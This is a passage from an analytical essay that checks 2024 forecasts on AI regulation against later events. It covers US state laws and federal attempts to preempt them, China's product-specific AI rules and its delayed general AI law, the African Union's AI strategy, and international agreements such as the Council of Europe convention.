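The American passage that Boston Global Forum reprinted does not mention the states. Ryan-Mosley's newsletter has one sentence on their plans for the year: "States, too, will be considering their own regulations." That prediction held, but it was a safe one, because by April 2024 state legislators had proposed more than 400 bills on AI. The main article's most serious omission was probably the states, since they went on to write most of the American rules that bind private AI companies. By the end of the year, Sentinella had already seen state regulation "bloom" (*Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance*, 2024).

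California was the busiest state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in about a month in the autumn of 2024. One requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their systems on. Another makes large providers offer a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or sound recording.

Newsom vetoed the most ambitious bill, SB 1047, on 29 September. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to write safety plans, include a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. Supporters wanted binding rules in place before a catastrophe. Opponents, including OpenAI and several prominent Democrats in Congress, said the bill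 would drive developers away and that the federal government should handle the issue.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. Ryan-Mosley had expected this idea of grading AI by use to spread, and Newsom used it to block regulation. His objection is weaker than it looks, because the bill was meant to address what a very capable model could do in anybody's hands, and a list of risky uses does not deal with that.

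A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. The law took effect in January 2026.

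New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. According to AI Law Tracker, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on California's and New York's. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) described the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework built by the states. Three large states with similar laws can get quite close to a national framework, because a developer is unlikely to write separate safety procedures for each state.

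### Washington's attempts to override state law

AI companies have complained that they face a different set of rules in every state, and Republican leaders in Washington have tried several times to stop this. Their first attempt was a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An effort to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed that December.

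Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in the order.

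An executive order cannot override a state law. That takes a conflicting federal law, or a regulation that Congress has given an agency the power to issue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has relied on this principle to contest every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still have discouraged some legislators, but six months after the order, the Associated Press found in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

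In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The time limit and the Democratic co-author made the proposal more serious than the ten-year ban, but Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws by early December 2026.

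### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Many of the new members want stricter AI rules, but Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a strict law would need either many Republican votes or Trump's signature. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought this favoured a modest law.

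Part of the industry also wants Congress to act. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, hoped the new majority would pay more attention to consumer protection and access to the technology's benefits. Companies could accept federal safety duties in return for an end to separate state laws, but Democrats whose own states have just written those laws have little reason to give them up without getting much in return.

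Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of the three-year override would then have to start again, with Democrats deciding which bills come to a vote.

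## China, Africa and the international bodies

The regulation forecast begins with what governments had achieved in 2023. In Boston Global Forum's copy, the Chinese example is "specific rules in China for things like recommender algorithms". That example was out of date, because China's rules on these algorithms, which pick the next video or product a user sees, had applied since March 2022. China's new rules in 2023 dealt with deepfakes and generative AI.

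Yang followed the article with a newsletter in January 2024 on what to expect from Beijing. It included a forecast about whether China would write a single law for all AI, which was specific enough to check.

### Separate rules for each kind of AI

Chinese regulators have usually waited for a kind of AI to become popular and then written rules for it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates these "targeted and binding regulations" to 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issues most of them, often jointly with other agencies.

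| Subject | In force | One of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deepfakes ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label fakes that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| Facial recognition | June 2025 | Offer people another way to prove who they are |
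| Labelling of AI-made content | September 2025 | Mark content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | Guard against users' emotional dependence |

This approach is fast. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and China's rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months later, even though officials had significantly revised their first draft, as DigiChina's *Forum* recounts. The EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to the AI Act.

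The drawback is that the rules overlap, so an app that generates videos and recommends them to its users has to follow several sets of rules at once. China is also one of several countries without a comprehensive legal definition of AI, according to White & Case.

A single law would also rank above measures like those in the table, which agencies can issue themselves. A law has to pass the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, recommended eventually moving the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into law. Zhi expected this to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Zhi also wanted a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, providers and users,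 which product-specific rules do not provide.

### The forecast of an AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it aimed to present a draft AI law to the legislature. In Yang's newsletter, Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits the DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, guessed that a draft was likely in 2024 but a finished law was not. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that, according to several sources, the first draft might not appear until late 2024.

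It was a safe guess by Webster that the law would not be finished in 2024. The Standing Committee normally discusses a bill at three separate sessions and publishes drafts for comment in between, so even a draft released that spring would probably not have become law by December. Webster's guess that a draft would appear was riskier, and it was wrong. The State Council put the law on its legislative plan again in May 2024, but the year ended without an official draft.

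Work on China's AI law seemed to lose momentum in 2025. The Standing Committee planned to consider 34 bills that year, but on AI it promised only to "intensify research", China Daily reported in March. When the State Council published its own plan in May, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of the law in the legislative committees' annual reports for 2025 on bills proposed by delegates.

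Lawmakers did amend the Cybersecurity Law. A spokesman for the Standing Committee's legislative office said the revision would respond to the new challenges AI creates online, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). Under the new Article 20, the state is to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies, though it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

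Officials began to sound more urgent in 2026. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March that the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its plan, published the same day. It told the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, but left open when, or whether, it would take up a bill.

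The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then made two similar promises. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that its spokesman Jiang Yi told a summer press conference that China would speed up work on the AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's technology department, said the commission would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) also reported that China still had no nationwide law specifically on AI.

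Repeated promises to hurry are weak evidence that a law is close, especially since officials gave no public date. Legal 500 reported that no official draft was public even after AI legislation had appeared in the legislature's plans for both 2025 and 2026. Webster's forecast of a draft in 2024 therefore failed, and no draft has appeared since that would make it right but late. If "likely" meant a 70% chance, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. His forecast that China would not finish the law in 2024 held, and would have held for 2025 too.

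### Why China has waited

Zhi defended the delay, arguing that AI is used in such different industries that a law covering all of them could easily end up as vague principles, while narrow rules can deal with a specific problem. Lawmakers would meanwhile learn what works from court cases and local experiments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this process in case studies of self-driving cars and AI in finance, which follow rules from local pilot projects to national standards.

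Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules perform. This is reasonable, but all three keep changing, so somebody could give the same reasons for waiting in 2030. In the same interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a law that would set out the values everyone in the industry has to consider and which authority handles each question, while leaving room for experiments. Lawmakers could write such a law without predicting the next technology.

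Economic priorities probably matter as much as legal method. Zhi wanted the law to put innovation and development first, and said the lack of rules hurts the industry most in the supply of training data. According to MLex, Chinese regulators are also reluctant to copy the EU's risk-based approach in full. Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules probably has not made them less reluctant.

While the general law stalled, regulators kept issuing narrower rules, but later than a reader might have expected in January 2024. None of the measures in the table took effect that year. Regulators spent much of it on standards and guidance, including a plan for national AI standards in June and a framework for AI safety in September, both listed by HSF Kramer. They also published draft labelling rules in September. A forecast of new binding rules on particular kinds of AI by the end of 2024 would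 therefore have come true only after its deadline.

The 2025 labelling rules are a narrow measure that grew out of an earlier one. The deepfake rules already required labels on some content, and in August 2023 a technical committee issued a guide to marking AI-made material. The 2025 rules extended this into a general system of visible and hidden labels, and they require online platforms to look for the hidden ones.

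The measures on AI companions, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies on 10 April 2026, cover a newer problem. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person. Some users have had relationships with such companions for months or years, and have told them things they had never told their families. According to a University of Cologne blog, the measures are the first national regulation in the world specifically for these services, and they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. China's old method clearly worked as intended here, since a general AI law drafted in 2023 might easily have missed the issue.

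### The negative list

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft AI law in August 2023 as advice to the government. Its best-known idea is a "negative list". China already uses such lists for investment, where businesses need permission only for the activities listed. Webster (2023) explained in *Forum* that companies would need permits for the kinds of AI development on the list, and that a new National AI Office would keep agencies from issuing conflicting rules.

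If the list included AI for controlling power grids, a company would need a permit before developing such a system, while the maker of a translation app would only have to file a record. The academy's draft also included human control requirements and social responsibility reports from the makers of foundation models.

Under the existing system, companies that offer chatbots to the public have to file information about their algorithms with the national regulator and about their models with local ones. MLex describes this as effectively a vetting process, in which officials ask about a product's purpose, training data, computing resources and security tests before it goes on sale. A negative list would apply some of that control earlier, while a product is being developed rather than when it is launched. Products not on the list could face less control than they do now, depending on how much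 checking was involved in filing a record.

Another group of scholars published a rival to the academy's plan in March 2024. CSET translated this draft as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Its first article puts the promotion of innovation and a healthy AI industry ahead of supervision and national security. Wang and colleagues contrast its flexible tiers with the academy's more centralised and precautionary system. In October 2026 Caixin reported on another proposal, from Zhejiang University.

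The negative list has had no legal effect. Without an official draft law, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials favour the list, the rival scholars' tiers or neither. Officials have recently emphasised "healthy development", which is closer to the language of the rival draft, but the phrase is too common in Chinese policy to prove much.

### The African Union's strategy

The 55-member African Union (AU) was preparing its first continental strategy on AI when the regulation forecast came out. In *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, Musoni (2024) expected the strategy's adoption to be a major milestone of the year. The consultancy africapractice (2024) expected it "early this year".

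The AU's development agency published a separate white paper in April. The strategy itself was still a draft awaiting validation in May, as the title page of the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) shows. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the final version in Accra on 18–19 July, according to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). Musoni's forecast therefore held, while the consultancy's came true late, since July is not early in the year.

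In the strategy, the AU asks governments to write national AI strategies, adapt existing laws on matters such as data protection, set up oversight, and invest in skills, data and computing power. The strategy is not a treaty, so it does not bind governments, and those that ignore it face no penalty. The AU can create binding duties through treaties, such as its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, but only for countries that ratify them.

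A declaration in April 2025 went further on funding. CIL (2025), the newsletter of a centre for international law in Singapore, describes commitments involving 52 African countries to build computing infrastructure under African control and create a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The declaration was also a political commitment and does not oblige any government to pay into the fund.

### Treaties, principles and panels

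The reporters' general prediction of action in 2024 is too vague to score for international bodies. Those bodies had a mixed record that year, and only one of their main results was legally binding.

That was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. The full treaty binds a country only once that country ratifies it. Countries that ratify must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's duties or address the risks in some other way. The convention exempts national security.

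The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its AI principles in May 2024. The principles are recommendations, but the OECD's definition of an AI system has influenced binding law. White & Case explains that the EU based the AI Act's definition on it, with some changes. Shared definitions can save companies some work, although American states still use several different ones.

Governments at the United Nations agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025. The advisory panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. The Star's *Brave new world* (2026) reports that it has 40 members and that Secretary-General António Guterres wants it to support "science-led governance".

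Countries have agreed most readily on texts that require little of them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 91 countries and organisations called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The United States and China signed, although the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. Safety campaigners complained that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public.
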